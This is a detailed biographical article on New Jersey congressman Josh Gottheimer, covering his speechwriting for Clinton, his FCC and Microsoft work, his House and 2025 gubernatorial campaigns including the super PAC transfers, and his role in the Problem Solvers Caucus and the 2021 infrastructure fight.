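# Josh Gottheimer's career: Clinton speechwriter, Microsoft executive and member of Congress

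## Education, speechwriting, the FCC and Microsoft

Josh Gottheimer, born in 1975, is a centrist Democrat who has represented New Jersey's 5th district in the US House since January 2017. The district covers most of Bergen County and parts of Passaic and Sussex counties, and he won a sixth term there in November 2026. He sits on the Financial Services and Intelligence committees and co-chairs a commission that is developing his party's policy on AI. Each House committee covers one area of government. It holds hearings, questions officials and revises bills before the full House votes on them. The chair comes from the majority party, and the senior member from the minority party is called the ranking member. Democrats are in the minority until January 2027, when they take control of the House and its committee chairs. A caucus is a much looser group, formed by members who share a cause, and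 has no formal power over bills. In a typical case, Gottheimer and the New York Republican Elise Stefanik started one together in September (Nitzberg, 2026, *Bipartisan duo launches congressional caucus to confront antisemitism at colleges*).

### Senate page, student and campaign aide

Gottheimer grew up in North Caldwell, a suburb northwest of Newark, and got his first job in politics at 16, as a Senate page under the New Jersey Democrat Frank Lautenberg in the summer of 1991. He told the Jewish Standard, a local paper, in 2014 that he found the position through a family friend, and that he fetched easels and coffee and saw the Senate up close. That interview, *‘And then the phone rang…’*, is the fullest account of his early career, but much of it rests on his word alone. He spent more summers in Washington working for the secretary of the Senate, House Speaker Tom Foley and the congressional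 broadcaster C-SPAN, where he helped manage a project on closed captions, then a new idea. He said in 2014 that he still couldn't code but knew how to talk to coders.

Gottheimer joined President Bill Clinton's re-election campaign in 1995. He worked on its rapid response team, which tracked Bob Dole, the eventual Republican nominee, and responded to his statements. He stayed on through his senior year at the University of Pennsylvania, commuting to campus by train, and received his bachelor's degree in 1997.

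A Thouron Award, which sends Penn graduates to British universities, then paid for a year at Pembroke College, Oxford. He studied the intersection of women's rights and American civil rights, with the historian Mary Frances Berry as his mentor, and began a doctorate. He does not seem to have finished it. Hachette Book Group's *Josh Gottheimer*, his publisher's biography from his law school years, describes him as still a doctoral candidate. In 2014 the Jewish Standard wrote that the research "was to have been a doctoral dissertation". The official congressional directory, which Voteview's *GOTTHEIMER, Josh S. (1975-)* reproduces, lists only his Penn degree and a 2004 law degree from Harvard.

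### The speechwriting office, 1998 to 2001

After his year at Oxford, Gottheimer returned to Washington, where he continued his research and supported himself by scooping ice cream at a Ben & Jerry's in Georgetown. Then the White House called about a speechwriting job. Two days later, as he tells it, his manager at the shop called to warn him that a man from the Secret Service had come in and asked a lot of questions.

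Short biographies usually date Gottheimer's start as a presidential speechwriter to 1998, when he was 23; *Three White House alums seek re-election to Congress in N.J* (Wildstein, 2022) is one example. The Clinton Presidential Library, which holds his papers, lists him that year as special assistant to the director of speechwriting, in charge of the office's interns, and as presidential speechwriter and staff director from 1999 to 2001. He could still have been 23 when he became a speechwriter by the library's dates, since he didn't turn 24 until March 1999. He was probably drafting speeches before he had the title, because his papers include folders for an event with college basketball champions in October 1998 and a Democratic National Committee dinner that December. He said there were eight speechwriters and that he did "a combination of getting my boss's dry-cleaning and writing for the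 president".

The papers run to 753 folders and about 51,000 pages. According to the library, Gottheimer specialized in sports events, videos and radio addresses. The files cover visits by the Detroit Red Wings in January 1999 and Hank Aaron in February, the women's World Cup soccer team that July, and the turkey pardon of November 2000. Dozens more folders hold short videotaped greetings to groups such as the National Farmers Union, and one is titled "Ooh-Aah Factoids". He also worked on more serious subjects, with binders on Selma, campaign finance and a Maryland gun safety law, and he wrote for the White House chief of staff, John Podesta. At least one Podesta speech, for the AFL-CIO union federation in October 1999, is in a folder marked "not used".

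His duties as staff director are less clear. Folders called "Assorted Writing Test", "Test Round Two" and "Personnel Fall 1999" suggest that he helped pick new writers. His personnel file might clarify his duties, but the Clinton Presidential Library keeps most of it closed for privacy.

For an ordinary speech, the speechwriter wrote a draft from research, memos and notes from discussions, then took it to the Oval Office. Policy advisers came along to answer technical questions, while the speechwriter explained, defended and fixed the text. "You are the last stop before the president's desk," Gottheimer told the Jewish Standard. He was in the room several days a week, though all he remembers of his first session is that the office was spinning and he was sweating.

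The folder list tracks the preparation of Clinton's 1999 State of the Union address almost to the hour. He gave the speech on January 19, during his impeachment trial in the Senate. The files include policy memos, memos from consultants, a two-volume fact book, a folder on themes and another on planning by Michael Waldman, who ran the speechwriting office. The research is divided into narrow topics, with separate biotechnology folders for arthritis, cancer, the common cold, diabetes, hepatitis C, obesity and Parkinson's disease.

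The drafts of the 1999 address are numbered. Drafts 99.12 and 99.13 both date from January 14, as does a reading draft for a session in the Roosevelt Room, a meeting room across the hall from the Oval Office. The writers had reached 99.19 by 3 p.m. on January 18 and produced three more numbered versions in the next nine and a half hours. The last of these, 99.22, is marked 12:30 a.m. on January 19, the day the speech was due that evening. The drafts of the 2000 address fill five binders. Gottheimer recalled in Roll Call's *State of the Union* how many drafts there were in those years and how late the speech came together, and the timestamps support his account.

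The Conference Board's *Josh Gottheimer*, a biography from his early years in Congress, credits him with helping to draft two State of the Union addresses. The files for the 1999 and 2000 addresses are consistent with that, though the folder titles don't show which lines he wrote. He also kept a binder of drafts for the 1998 address, but Clinton delivered it that January, before Gottheimer joined the staff.

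### "Ripples of Hope", three campaigns, Ford and Burson-Marsteller

When the 2000 election ended in a dispute over Florida's votes, Gottheimer went to Florida to work on an investigation of Katherine Harris, the state official who had overseen the count. He then joined his Oxford mentor, Berry, at the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body that investigates and reports on discrimination. Just before law school and into his first year there, he compiled *Ripples of Hope*, a collection of American civil rights speeches. He read thousands of speeches to choose them and wrote the explanatory text. The book covers the movements for women, African Americans, Hispanic Americans and gay and transgender people. This is close to what he had been studying at Oxford, so the book may include some of his doctoral work. He later worked with Berry on a second book, *Power in Words*, about Barack Obama's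 speeches.

In Gottheimer's third year at Harvard Law School, a friend in Arkansas asked him to set up a speechwriting operation for Wesley Clark, a retired general seeking the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. Gottheimer went and stayed with the campaign, sending papers back to Cambridge and returning for exams. Clark had never run for office and, in Gottheimer's view, had started too late. He dropped out after a few months. John Kerry's campaign manager then wanted a speechwriter to travel with Kerry, and Gottheimer took the job after finishing law school.

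Gottheimer joined Hillary Clinton's 2008 campaign years after earning his law degree. Mark Penn, the pollster and consultant who was its chief strategist, brought him on as an adviser, according to The Intercept's *Who’s the Mystery Man Behind the Latest Pelosi Putsch?* (2018). A short biography, UUA's *Josh Gottheimer*, describes him as a speechwriter for Clinton as well as for Clark and Kerry.

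Between the Kerry and Clinton campaigns, he had moved into business. "Losing stinks," he said of Kerry's defeat, and he went to Ford. He was its director of strategic communications and oversaw corporate advertising, according to *Josh Gottheimer, Senior Counselor to the Chairman, to Step Down* (2012), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He later worked for the FCC, which regulates US telecommunications and broadcasting. The Conference Board's biography adds that he "worked on the first American hybrid", which, given his job, most likely means marketing the car to the public. The Jewish Standard says he joined Ford at 28, but he was already 29 when Kerry lost.

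In 2006 he became an executive vice president at Burson-Marsteller, a large public relations firm. The FCC and the trade press confirm the title. According to The Intercept, Penn, the firm's chief executive, hired Gottheimer, who reported directly to him. Gottheimer's official biographies name no client or project from his years at the firm, and The Conference Board's biography doesn't mention Burson-Marsteller.

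The Intercept's article is hostile to both Gottheimer and Penn, and it looks wrong in calling Gottheimer "Penn's assistant" in the Clinton White House. The Clinton Library places him in the speechwriting office throughout and mentions no such post. The later links the article describes between the two men, at Burson-Marsteller and in the 2008 campaign, are more specific and fit the dates of Gottheimer's other jobs.

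### The FCC, 2010 to 2012

In 2010 Julius Genachowski, then chairman of the FCC, hired Gottheimer from Burson-Marsteller as his senior counselor. Gottheimer worked for the chairman, who sets the agency's agenda and runs its staff, and had no vote on the decisions made by its five commissioners. He was to oversee the agency's dealings with Congress, the press, other governments and the public, according to Adweek's *Burson-Marsteller EVP Leaves To Join FCC as Senior Counselor to Chairman*. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that he would also look for ways to use communications networks in health care, education and energy.

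By the time the FCC announced his departure on June 20, 2012, Gottheimer had taken on more duties. He had become Genachowski's principal adviser on privacy, cybersecurity and children's use of technology. He had also worked on reviews of large mergers, the fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and "incentive auctions", in which television stations give up airwaves in return for a share of what wireless companies pay for them. Genachowski credited him with a key role in "nearly every one of our accomplishments", though such praise is common in farewell notices. Gottheimer also mentions net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2014 he said he was depressed by the court rulings that had since gone against it.

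Gottheimer was the first director of a new team for public-private initiatives, the part of the job most clearly his own. The team aimed to get companies to act without ordering them to. "We looked for anything that you could get away with not regulating," he said.

Its biggest project was Connect2Compete, a plan to get poor families online, which the FCC announced in November 2011. About a third of American homes, some 35 million, had no broadband at the time, Svensson (2011) reported in *Cable cos. to offer $9.95 broadband for poor homes*. Cable companies would sell eligible families two years of service at $9.95 a month plus tax, with no modem rental and a way to avoid installation fees. The average price was then $45, an FCC official said in International Business Times' *Cheaper Broadband, PCs Coming to Low-Income Families*. Other companies offered cheap computers. Microsoft, which would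 employ Gottheimer within a few years, pledged PCs with Office for $250.

To qualify, a family needed a child in the free school lunch program. It also had to have gone without broadband for the previous 90 days, according to Converge Digest, a telecommunications news site. The FCC described a narrower rule for a May 2012 pilot with the cable company Cox, which excluded only families who had Cox's own broadband at any time in the previous 90 days. Families also could not owe Cox money or equipment. The general rule reserved the offer for people who were not yet online, which was the scheme's purpose. It also protected the companies by preventing poor families who already paid full price from switching to the discount.

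The companies contributed by charging less than they otherwise would have. The FCC valued the whole package at $4 billion and said it could reach 15 to 25 million people. Converge Digest noted that the cable companies' share would come to more than $2.5 billion only if every eligible family signed up. The headline figures therefore measure what was offered, and if one family in ten had accepted, the cable discounts would have been worth about a tenth of the advertised sum.

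Comcast had already started a similar plan of its own, Internet Essentials, in the summer of 2011, before the FCC announced its plan. Comcast's *Connect to Compete Expands with Cable Industry Partners* shows that the widely quoted claim that the participating companies reached 86 percent of American households includes Comcast's territory. The FCC brought other cable companies to a similar price and recruited computer makers and charities to work with them. A nonprofit under Kelley Dunne, who ran the digital literacy group One Economy, took charge of the scheme. The FCC planned to start in a few cities in spring 2012 and cover the country by September. Gottheimer left in July, before the national launch.

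Evidence of its results is patchy, and much of that evidence comes from the industry. Cox was still selling a Connect2Compete plan a decade or so later. In a survey of Cox customers on that plan or on a federal subsidy, about half had home internet for the first time and 70 percent said it helped them find a new or better job, according to Telecompetitor's *Study*. NCTA, the cable industry's lobby, called Cox's results "overwhelmingly positive" in *How Cox's Low-Cost Internet Plans Are Changing Lives*. A survey of people who signed up can't show how many would have bought broadband anyway.

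A better test, of Comcast's separate plan, compared low-income households in Comcast's territory with similar households elsewhere. About two thirds of the plan's subscribers would not otherwise have had internet service, while the rest had switched from a competitor or would have signed up anyway. Having the plan made no difference to whether people applied for jobs online. If Connect2Compete had similar effects, it got a fair number of families online but helped their job prospects less than Cox's survey implies.

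Gottheimer's team also worked on smaller projects. He led an effort with police, phone companies and manufacturers against cell phone theft. He worked with wireless carriers on the system that sends emergency alerts to phones, and with the Department of Education on digital textbooks. Another partnership promised more than 100,000 call center jobs in the United States, but the FCC's notice does not include a count of jobs created. After leaving Washington, he helped set up JerseyOn, a nonprofit similar to Connect2Compete, to bring high-speed internet to low-income students in New Jersey.

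### Microsoft

Gottheimer moved back to New Jersey around the time he left the FCC. He told the Jewish Standard that he had already decided to become a technology consultant when Microsoft called. He became general manager for corporate strategy, working on privacy and on the company's expansion into cloud computing and e-commerce. He split his time evenly between an office in Ridgewood, near his home, and headquarters in Washington State. His biographies give no exact dates for the job. According to The Intercept, Penn joined Microsoft in 2012 and brought him in, and he was certainly there in 2014.

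In July 2012, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Penn from Burson-Marsteller as a corporate vice president for "strategic and special projects" (Microsoft, 2012). The Intercept reports that Penn then built a "guerrilla PR operation" against Google in Washington, and that Gottheimer joined it. If so, he was part of a political-style campaign inside a software company, and his rapid response experience suited him to the work. But The Intercept gives no example of what he did there, and Gottheimer's own account of the job is about strategy.

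The best-known product of Microsoft's fight with Google was an advertising campaign that began in November 2012. It warned shoppers that they would get "scroogled" if they relied on Google's shopping search, and it ran on NBC and CNN and in major newspapers, according to MPR News' *Microsoft ads deride Google as bad place to shop* (2012). Critics saw Mark Penn's influence in the campaign. The New Republic's *Microsoft's Scroogle Ads and Mark Penn* criticized Microsoft for running its wider effort against Google like a political campaign. Microsoft said that Penn "had little to do with Scroogled", according to MarTech's *Microsoft Dropping “Scroogled” Ads That Attack Google*. Penn's role is disputed, and any role for Gottheimer is a guess, because none of these reports connects him with the ads.

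CNBC still identified Gottheimer as a former Microsoft executive in autumn 2026, in a report on his technology shares reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Gottheimer*. His contacts mattered more when he decided to run for Congress. Fox (2025) writes in *A brief electoral history of Josh Gottheimer* that almost nobody in New Jersey politics knew who he was when he moved back, but he had spent years among the Clintons' circle and in corporate offices. In early 2015 he started asking the people he knew there for campaign money.

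## Campaigns for the House and for governor

### The 2016 race against Scott Garrett

Gottheimer began raising money in early 2015 to run against Scott Garrett, a Republican who had held the 5th district since 2003. Garrett had won all seven of his House elections with at least 55 percent of the vote, according to The Washington Times (2016). At the time, the district leaned Republican and included part of rural Warren County.

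Garrett was well to the right of most New Jersey Republicans. He helped found the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, and in 2006 he was the only member from the state to vote against renewing the Voting Rights Act. WNYC's *North Jersey Republican Is a Top Target for Democrats Wanting to Reclaim* reported that he voted against a bill he had co-sponsored to provide medical care for 9/11 rescue workers. He also opposed a transportation bill with $8.4 billion for New Jersey, arguing that it set up a six-year program but funded only half of it.

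Garrett chaired the House Financial Services Committee's subcommittee on capital markets, which also covers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies. The post mattered a good deal to financial firms, and he relied heavily on them for campaign money. Some accounts mistakenly call him the chairman of the full committee.

In 2015 Politico reported that Garrett had told colleagues in a closed meeting that he wouldn't pay his dues to the National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's House campaign arm, because it supported gay candidates. Garrett called the story a "fabrication", according to WNYC. He also gave a narrower version, reported in HuffPost's *GOP Congressman Haunted By Anti-Gay Comments Loses Re-Election In New Jersey*, in which gay people were free to run but the party shouldn't back candidates who favored same-sex marriage. That version disputes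 why he withheld the money more than whether he withheld it.

Democrats, students and gay rights groups then pressed Garrett's donors to drop him. Wall Street firms cut their contributions, and some of his donors switched to Gottheimer, who gave them little reason to worry about their business interests. At fundraisers Gottheimer called himself "very fiscally conservative", cited Ronald Reagan and played down being a Democrat. In public he promised to defend abortion rights and gay rights and not to raise taxes.

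The super PAC of another business group, the National Association of Realtors, ran a television ad praising Gottheimer as a bipartisan businessman who would "protect the 30-year mortgage". *Garrett-Gottheimer House race draws big bucks from Realtor group* (Jackson, 2016) described the ad as political payback against Garrett. The group most likely opposed him because his subcommittee had power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which support the mortgage market.

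Gottheimer's campaign raised about $4.3 million, roughly double Garrett's total, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Gottheimer defeats Rep. Garrett in 5th Congressional District*. Outside Democratic groups spent more, $6.4 million, to help him. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, ran its first general election ad of 2016 in the district. Its ad "Dixie" suggested that Garrett would fit in better in Alabama, according to Roll Call's *Republican Scott Garrett Defeated in New Jersey’s 5th District* (2016). WHYY's *Seven-term Republican New Jersey congressman ousted* reported that Gottheimer called Garrett a bigot and Garrett called him a liar.

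Gottheimer won by 172,587 votes to 157,690, or 51.1 percent to 46.7, while Donald Trump narrowly carried the district. Some reports from the next day, including one by CBS News, gave a closer result, 50.5 percent to 47.2, because officials were still counting absentee and provisional ballots.

Garrett won Passaic, Sussex and Warren counties by a combined margin of about 18,900 votes but lost Bergen, the district's other county, by about 33,800. Gottheimer got 135,681 votes in Bergen, almost four fifths of his total, according to the State of New Jersey's *Official List Candidates for House of Representatives* (2016). The State of New Jersey's *General Election Results* (2016) shows that Gottheimer carried Hackensack by 10,570 to 2,692, a lead equal to more than half his margin in the whole district, and lost suburbs such as Franklin Lakes and Mahwah.

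The dues story and the shift in campaign money set 2016 apart from Garrett's earlier wins, but their effects are hard to separate because the story helped drive money away from him. The addition of Hackensack and Democratic Teaneck to the district doesn't explain the upset, since both joined before the 2012 election and Garrett still won by 12 points in 2012 and 2014. Presidential-year turnout doesn't explain it either, because 2012 was also a presidential year.

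### Re-election and a safer district

Gottheimer has won every general election since then. His closest was in 2020.

| Year | Republican opponent | Gottheimer | Opponent | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | John McCann | 56.2% | 42.5% | 13.7 |
| 2020 | Frank Pallotta | 53.2% | 45.6% | 7.6 |
| 2022 | Frank Pallotta | 54.7% | 44.3% | 10.4 |
| 2024 | Mary Jo-Ann Guinchard | 54.6% | 43.3% | 11.3 |
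| 2026 | Sean Kirrane | 62.6% | 34.4% | 28.2 |

The 2026 percentages match the county returns, apart from rounding. Gottheimer led by 77,212 votes in Bergen County and 1,299 in Passaic County and trailed by 756 in Sussex County, for a net lead of 77,755 out of 276,438 votes, or 28.1 percentage points.

Gottheimer has faced one serious primary challenge, in 2020, when Arati Kreibich ran against him from the left. He told voters that she was probably their candidate if they preferred "Bernie Sanders, socialized medicine and extremism". Nancy Pelosi and Hakeem Jeffries endorsed him, and he won with 70.1 percent of the vote.

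New Jersey's redistricting commission made Gottheimer's seat safer in December 2021 by removing all of Warren County and some of Sussex and adding towns in Bergen. Trump narrowly won the old district in 2016, but Hillary Clinton would have won the current one by 52.1 percent to 44.7, according to Inside Elections' *New Jersey 5th District*.

Gottheimer's margins were only partly due to the new map. Kamala Harris carried the district by only 1.5 points in 2024, when he won it by more than 11. In 2026, a very good year for Democrats, he ran about eight points better than Senator Cory Booker, who won the district by 20. In these campaigns he emphasized his bipartisan record and his opponents' extremism. He called Pallotta a "far-right extremist" in 2022, after critics had accused him of helping Pallotta win the Republican primary because Pallotta would be easier to beat. In 2024 he started attacking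 "MAGA Mary" Guinchard the day after the Bergen County Republicans endorsed her.

He raised far more for these races than he spent. By October 2022 he had raised $7.9 million for the 2022 election, spent $2.5 million and had $14 million in the bank. Two years later he had more than $20 million. He has also raised over $12 million for other Democrats in the past decade, according to the New Jersey Globe, a political news site. That fundraising helps explain his standing with party leaders who are more liberal than he is.

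### The 2025 run for governor

Gottheimer entered the race for governor on November 15, 2024, ten days after winning his fifth House term. He announced at a diner in Bergen County and promised to make the state more affordable, according to FOX 5 NY's *Rep. Josh Gottheimer announces run for New Jersey Governor*. His main proposal was to cut property taxes by 15 percent. His campaign manager claimed in a memo to supporters, *Campaign Updates and Path to Victory*, that no other candidate had a plan to make life more affordable (Brossard, 2025).

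Within days of the launch, his congressional office spent more than 10 percent of its taxpayer-funded budget on digital ads, according to Bredderman (2025) in *Gottheimer spent more than 10% of public-funded office budget on ads*.

At the first Democratic debate, in February 2025, Newark mayor Ras Baraka and Jersey City mayor Steven Fulop attacked Gottheimer's support for the Laken Riley Act. The law requires federal officers to detain immigrants who are in the country illegally if police arrest them for theft, burglary or certain other crimes. Gottheimer replied that murderers, rapists and people who "break into people's homes" shouldn't be here. He didn't address the harder cases of people arrested for shoplifting but not convicted.

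His advertising tried to show that he would stand up to Trump. One ad, made with AI, showed him boxing the president. A more conventional one in late May used the line "While they're fighting each other, Josh Gottheimer is fighting for you" and named utility companies, taxes, Trump and the Republican Jack Ciattarelli as his targets. Wildstein (2025) printed the script in *New Gottheimer ad pledges to fight Trump, make N.J. more affordable*.

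### How the congressional money reached a super PAC

Gottheimer had more than $20 million in his congressional account but no direct way to spend it on his campaign for governor. He had joined New Jersey's public financing program, which gives matching funds to candidates who accept limits on what they raise and spend. His campaign could spend no more than $8.7 million on the primary, and the program's contribution limits ruled out a large transfer from the congressional account. The New Jersey Election Law Enforcement Commission, the state's campaign finance agency, had also advised in 2023 that any ads the congressional campaign bought in coordination with his state campaign would count toward the cap. He could have avoided the cap by turning down the matching funds.

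State law puts no such limits on a super PAC, provided it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. In early February, a new super PAC called Affordable New Jersey spent nearly $1 million on an ad about Gottheimer's tax plan (Fox, 2025, *Pro-Gottheimer group spending $1 million on ad touting tax plan*). Its ads looked much like his own campaign's because both used stock footage he had posted on YouTube. Posting footage publicly lets a super PAC use it in ads without talking to the candidate. Gottheimer repeatedly declined to tell reporters whether his congressional campaign was funding the super PAC (Fox, 2025, *Gottheimer doesn’t deny that his congressional campaign is funding gubernatorial super PAC*).

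Gottheimer's congressional campaign transferred about $11.8 million to the super PAC Affordable New Jersey between January and June 2025. The widely quoted figure of $9.6 million comes from the campaign's April filing, which listed $9,599,501 in transfers for the first quarter alone, according to *Gottheimer's super PAC received nearly $10 million from his congressional campaign* (Fox, 2025). The next filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (Josh Gottheimer for Congress, 2025), lists four more payments in May and June, including one of $1,736,682 two weeks before the primary.

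Fox judged the transfers legal under state law, but their status under federal law was less settled. Federal law lets a congressional campaign give its money away for any lawful purpose other than personal use. But a 2002 law restricts "soft money", political money raised outside federal limits. Under that law, a group that a member of Congress establishes, finances, maintains or controls may spend only money that complies with federal contribution limits, even in a state election. In 2006 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) advised one congressman that a gift equal to 25 percent of a group's receipts would count as financing it, given his other ties to the group.

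Mikie Sherrill, another House member running for governor, asked the FEC in January 2025 how the rule applied to gifts of up to $5 million. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, opposed the request, according to Sludge's *Sherrill Seeks to Skirt Soft Money Ban, Watchdog Warns* (2025). The Institute for Free Speech's *AOR 2025-01 (Mikie Sherrill)* (2025) argued that a transfer of any size was allowed. FEC lawyers circulated two competing drafts. *AO 2025-01 (Sherrill) Draft A* (Stevenson, Stipanovic and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a campaign could give the money to a group but would be financing that group if its gifts reached 25 percent of the group's receipts over the previous 12 months.

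Sherrill withdrew the question on March 11, two days before the commissioners were due to discuss it, so they never ruled. The FEC's *AO 2025-01* (2025) records the withdrawal. Fox suspected she had asked to hamper Gottheimer, since she had only $184,000 left in her own congressional account.

Gottheimer's share of Affordable New Jersey's funding was far above the 25 percent threshold. The group spent $11,762,738 on the race, according to NJ ELEC's *2025 Gubernatorial Primary Election Tops All State Elections* (2025), slightly less than his congressional campaign had given it. It would have needed to raise more than $47 million for his share to fall below a quarter. His best defense, which the draft didn't consider, is probably that the ban is meant to stop big donors from getting around contribution limits, and his congressional campaign had raised its money under those limits. The ban's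 purpose would then matter mainly if the group also took large checks from other donors.

### Fourth place

Gottheimer finished fourth of six in the June 10 primary with 11.8 percent of the vote. Sherrill won with 34 percent and went on to become governor. Gottheimer carried only one of the state's 21 counties, Bergen, where he beat her by 37 percent to 23.

Gottheimer lost to Sherrill despite having more money behind him. His campaign spent $8.7 million, and NJ ELEC counts another $15.3 million from outside groups, for a total of $24.1 million against Sherrill's $15.9 million. The outside figure may be a little high because it includes $1.4 million from Workers for a Better NJ, which the agency lists under Gottheimer in one table and under Fulop in another. Without that money, his total is still well above Sherrill's. He could have spent more, but as the primary went on he decided against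 putting the rest of his congressional account into the super PAC, according to *Gottheimer rebuilding campaign warchest, raises $525k in Q3* (Fox, 2025). Sean Spiller, the teachers' union president, had $40 million behind him and finished below Gottheimer.

His opponents argued, in effect, that he lost because he was too conservative for Democratic primary voters, and their best evidence was his vote on the Laken Riley Act. The other explanation is that he had little following outside North Jersey.

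The county figures fit the local explanation better. Bergen has about a tenth of the state's people. If it also cast about a tenth of the primary vote, he got roughly 9 percent in the rest of the state, a quarter of his share in Bergen. Democrats in Bergen knew his record best and had seen him vote with Republicans for years, yet they were by far the most willing to support him. His endorsements also seem to fit the local explanation. Most of the current and former House members who backed him came from other states, and one of the few from New Jersey, Albio Sires, later switched to Sherrill.

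He may still have lost votes because of his ideology. Bergen's Democrats may be more moderate than those in Newark or Jersey City, and he had closer ties to the party in Bergen, which received $45,000 from his congressional campaign in May. Even so, 63 percent of Bergen's primary voters chose other candidates.

The loss cost him money, but he kept his House seat, which wasn't up for election until 2026. He had $8.9 million left in his congressional account, Wildstein reported in *Gottheimer has nearly $9 million left in federal campaign account*. By April 2026 he was back to $11.1 million, the most of any House member from New Jersey, according to Fox's *Gottheimer now has $11 million in campaign warchest* (2026). No Democrat ran against him in that year's primary.

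## The Problem Solvers Caucus and his voting record

Gottheimer's claim to be bipartisan rests largely on the Problem Solvers Caucus, a group of House Democrats and Republicans who try to agree on bills and then vote for them together. He was its Democratic co-chair from early 2017, soon after he took office, until January 2025. Tom Suozzi of New York succeeded him, and Gottheimer became one of four vice chairs, according to an announcement by the Problem Solvers Caucus (2025). Many biographies don't mention that he is no longer co-chair.

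### How the caucus works

The caucus grew out of No Labels, a nonprofit that promotes bipartisanship and doesn't disclose its donors. According to *Bipartisan Political Brands* (Clarke and Byrnes, 2026), the caucus began as informal meetings of members from both chambers and formally organized in the House in 2017. Tom Reed, a New York Republican who had taken part since 2013, became Gottheimer's first co-chair. The caucus stayed close to No Labels, and in November 2017 Gottheimer and other members welcomed two senators as the nonprofit's honorary co-chairs. In 2023 Gottheimer denounced No Labels' plan to run a third-party presidential ticket, but a few months later he co-headlined a No Labels call during the rush to avert a government shutdown, The Intercept (2023) reported.

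The caucus has roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. A new member is supposed to join with someone from the other party, though Clarke and Byrnes found a Republican who seems to have joined alone. The caucus had 49 members in January 2025 and 43 in July 2026.

To endorse a bill, the caucus needs the support of 75 percent of its members, including at least half of each party's. The second condition matters mainly when one party outnumbers the other. In 2019, the caucus allowed up to 24 members from each party. At that size, an endorsement took 36 votes, so even a unanimous party needed 12 from the other side, or half its members. The threshold is high for a House caucus. In 2019, the centrist New Democrat Coalition needed only a simple majority, while the hard-line House Freedom Caucus needed 80 percent, according to Roll Call's *What’s in a position?* (2019).

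Once the caucus endorses a bill, the members who opposed it are supposed to vote for it on the floor anyway. In a closely divided House, a group that really did this would have a lot of power. Clarke and Byrnes found that the caucus has always had more members than the gap in seats between the two parties. But the majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote, so a small bloc can stop a bill much more easily than it can pass one of its own.

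Critics doubt that the caucus achieves much. The late Arizona Democrat Raúl Grijalva called it "more of a political cover operation" than a legislative one. Clarke and Byrnes found, however, that between 2015 and the end of 2024, about 30 percent of caucus members did better at advancing bills than expected given their seniority, majority status and committee posts, compared with 21 percent of other House members. But members who like working with the other party probably choose to join, so the caucus may not be what made them effective.

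### The infrastructure dispute of 2021

In August 2021 Democrats held the White House and narrow control of both chambers of Congress, and they were trying to pass two big bills. The infrastructure bill, with $550 billion in new spending on roads, bridges, broadband and water projects, passed the Senate 69 to 30 on August 10. The other, later called Build Back Better, would have spent $3.5 trillion on paid family leave, preschool, child tax credits, Medicare benefits and clean energy.

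Republicans opposed the larger bill, so Democrats planned to use budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass economic legislation with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Both chambers first had to adopt a budget resolution. The Senate did so on August 11, but the House still had to adopt it.

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said she wouldn't hold a vote on infrastructure until the Senate had passed the larger social spending bill. Her plan gave moderates, who cared most about infrastructure, a reason to support the social spending that progressives wanted. Progressives also threatened to withhold their votes on infrastructure until then to keep the bills together, and most of the 96 members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus were willing to do so.

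Gottheimer and other moderates first asked Pelosi for a separate infrastructure vote. Then, on August 13, he and eight other Democrats wrote that they wouldn't consider voting for the budget resolution until the infrastructure bill had passed the House and become law. Democrats could lose only three votes if every Republican opposed the resolution, according to Roll Call's *Nine centrist House Democrats threaten to oppose budget without infrastructure* (2021), so four defectors could have stopped it. All nine were Democrats, so the threat didn't depend on the Problem Solvers Caucus or its voting rules. A week later, Gottheimer said he planned to support the budget resolution once the House had voted on infrastructure, so by his account the threat was to delay the larger bill.

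On August 23 a tenth Democrat, Stephanie Murphy of Florida, joined them, and Pelosi pulled the planned vote. The next day Pelosi offered a compromise in which the House would adopt the budget resolution as part of a procedural measure that also set a September 27 deadline for a vote on infrastructure. The measure passed 220 to 212, and all ten voted for it. The deal gave them a date for the infrastructure vote but no promise about the size or contents of the larger bill, according to WHYY's *House narrowly approves $3.5 trillion budget blueprint* (2021).

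No Labels declared victory. Its co-executive director, Liz Morrison, wrote in a private memo obtained by The Intercept (2021) that Pelosi could no longer use infrastructure "as leverage to force Democratic moderates to vote for a reconciliation bill". Bresnahan, Palmer and Sherman, of the newsletter Punchbowl News, thought progressives had regained the leverage, since they could still vote down the infrastructure bill. They turned out to be right. The deadline wasn't binding, and over the next few weeks Pelosi put off the vote several times because progressives wouldn't support the bill.

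On October 1, Gottheimer said that Pelosi had "breached her firm, public commitment" and accused a "small far left faction" of using Freedom Caucus tactics (Insider NJ, *GOTTHEIMER STATEMENT ON INFRASTRUCTURE*, 2021). His complaint about the deadline was fair, but the one about tactics was weaker because his own group had threatened to block its party's budget seven weeks earlier. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York progressive, replied that the August deal had tied the September date to the $3.5 trillion bill, so challenging the spending also put the date in question.

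The dispute ended on November 5. Pelosi had planned votes on both bills that day, but moderates wouldn't vote for the larger one until they had an official estimate of its cost. President Biden phoned the progressives and asked them to trust that he had a commitment from Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat whose vote the larger bill needed in the Senate. Most of them agreed to pass the infrastructure bill first. In return, Gottheimer's group promised to vote for the larger bill if the estimate was close to the White House's figures.

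The infrastructure bill passed 228 to 206 and became law that month. Six Democrats voted against it and 13 Republicans voted for it, according to PBS's *House approves infrastructure bill* (2021). Without the Republican votes, it would have failed. Gottheimer's group kept its promise, and the larger bill passed the House later in November. In December, Manchin said on Fox News that he was "done" with the larger bill, and it died in the Senate. Some of its climate and energy measures were included in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which Gottheimer supported.

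Progressives who had opposed splitting the bills argued that doing so destroyed their leverage once infrastructure had passed. Some Republicans in the Problem Solvers Caucus agreed and were pleased. Nicole Malliotakis of New York said that "we all knew that once infrastructure passed Build Back Better would die", according to Fox Business' *Progressives, moderate Republicans said BBB would die if House passed infrastructure*.

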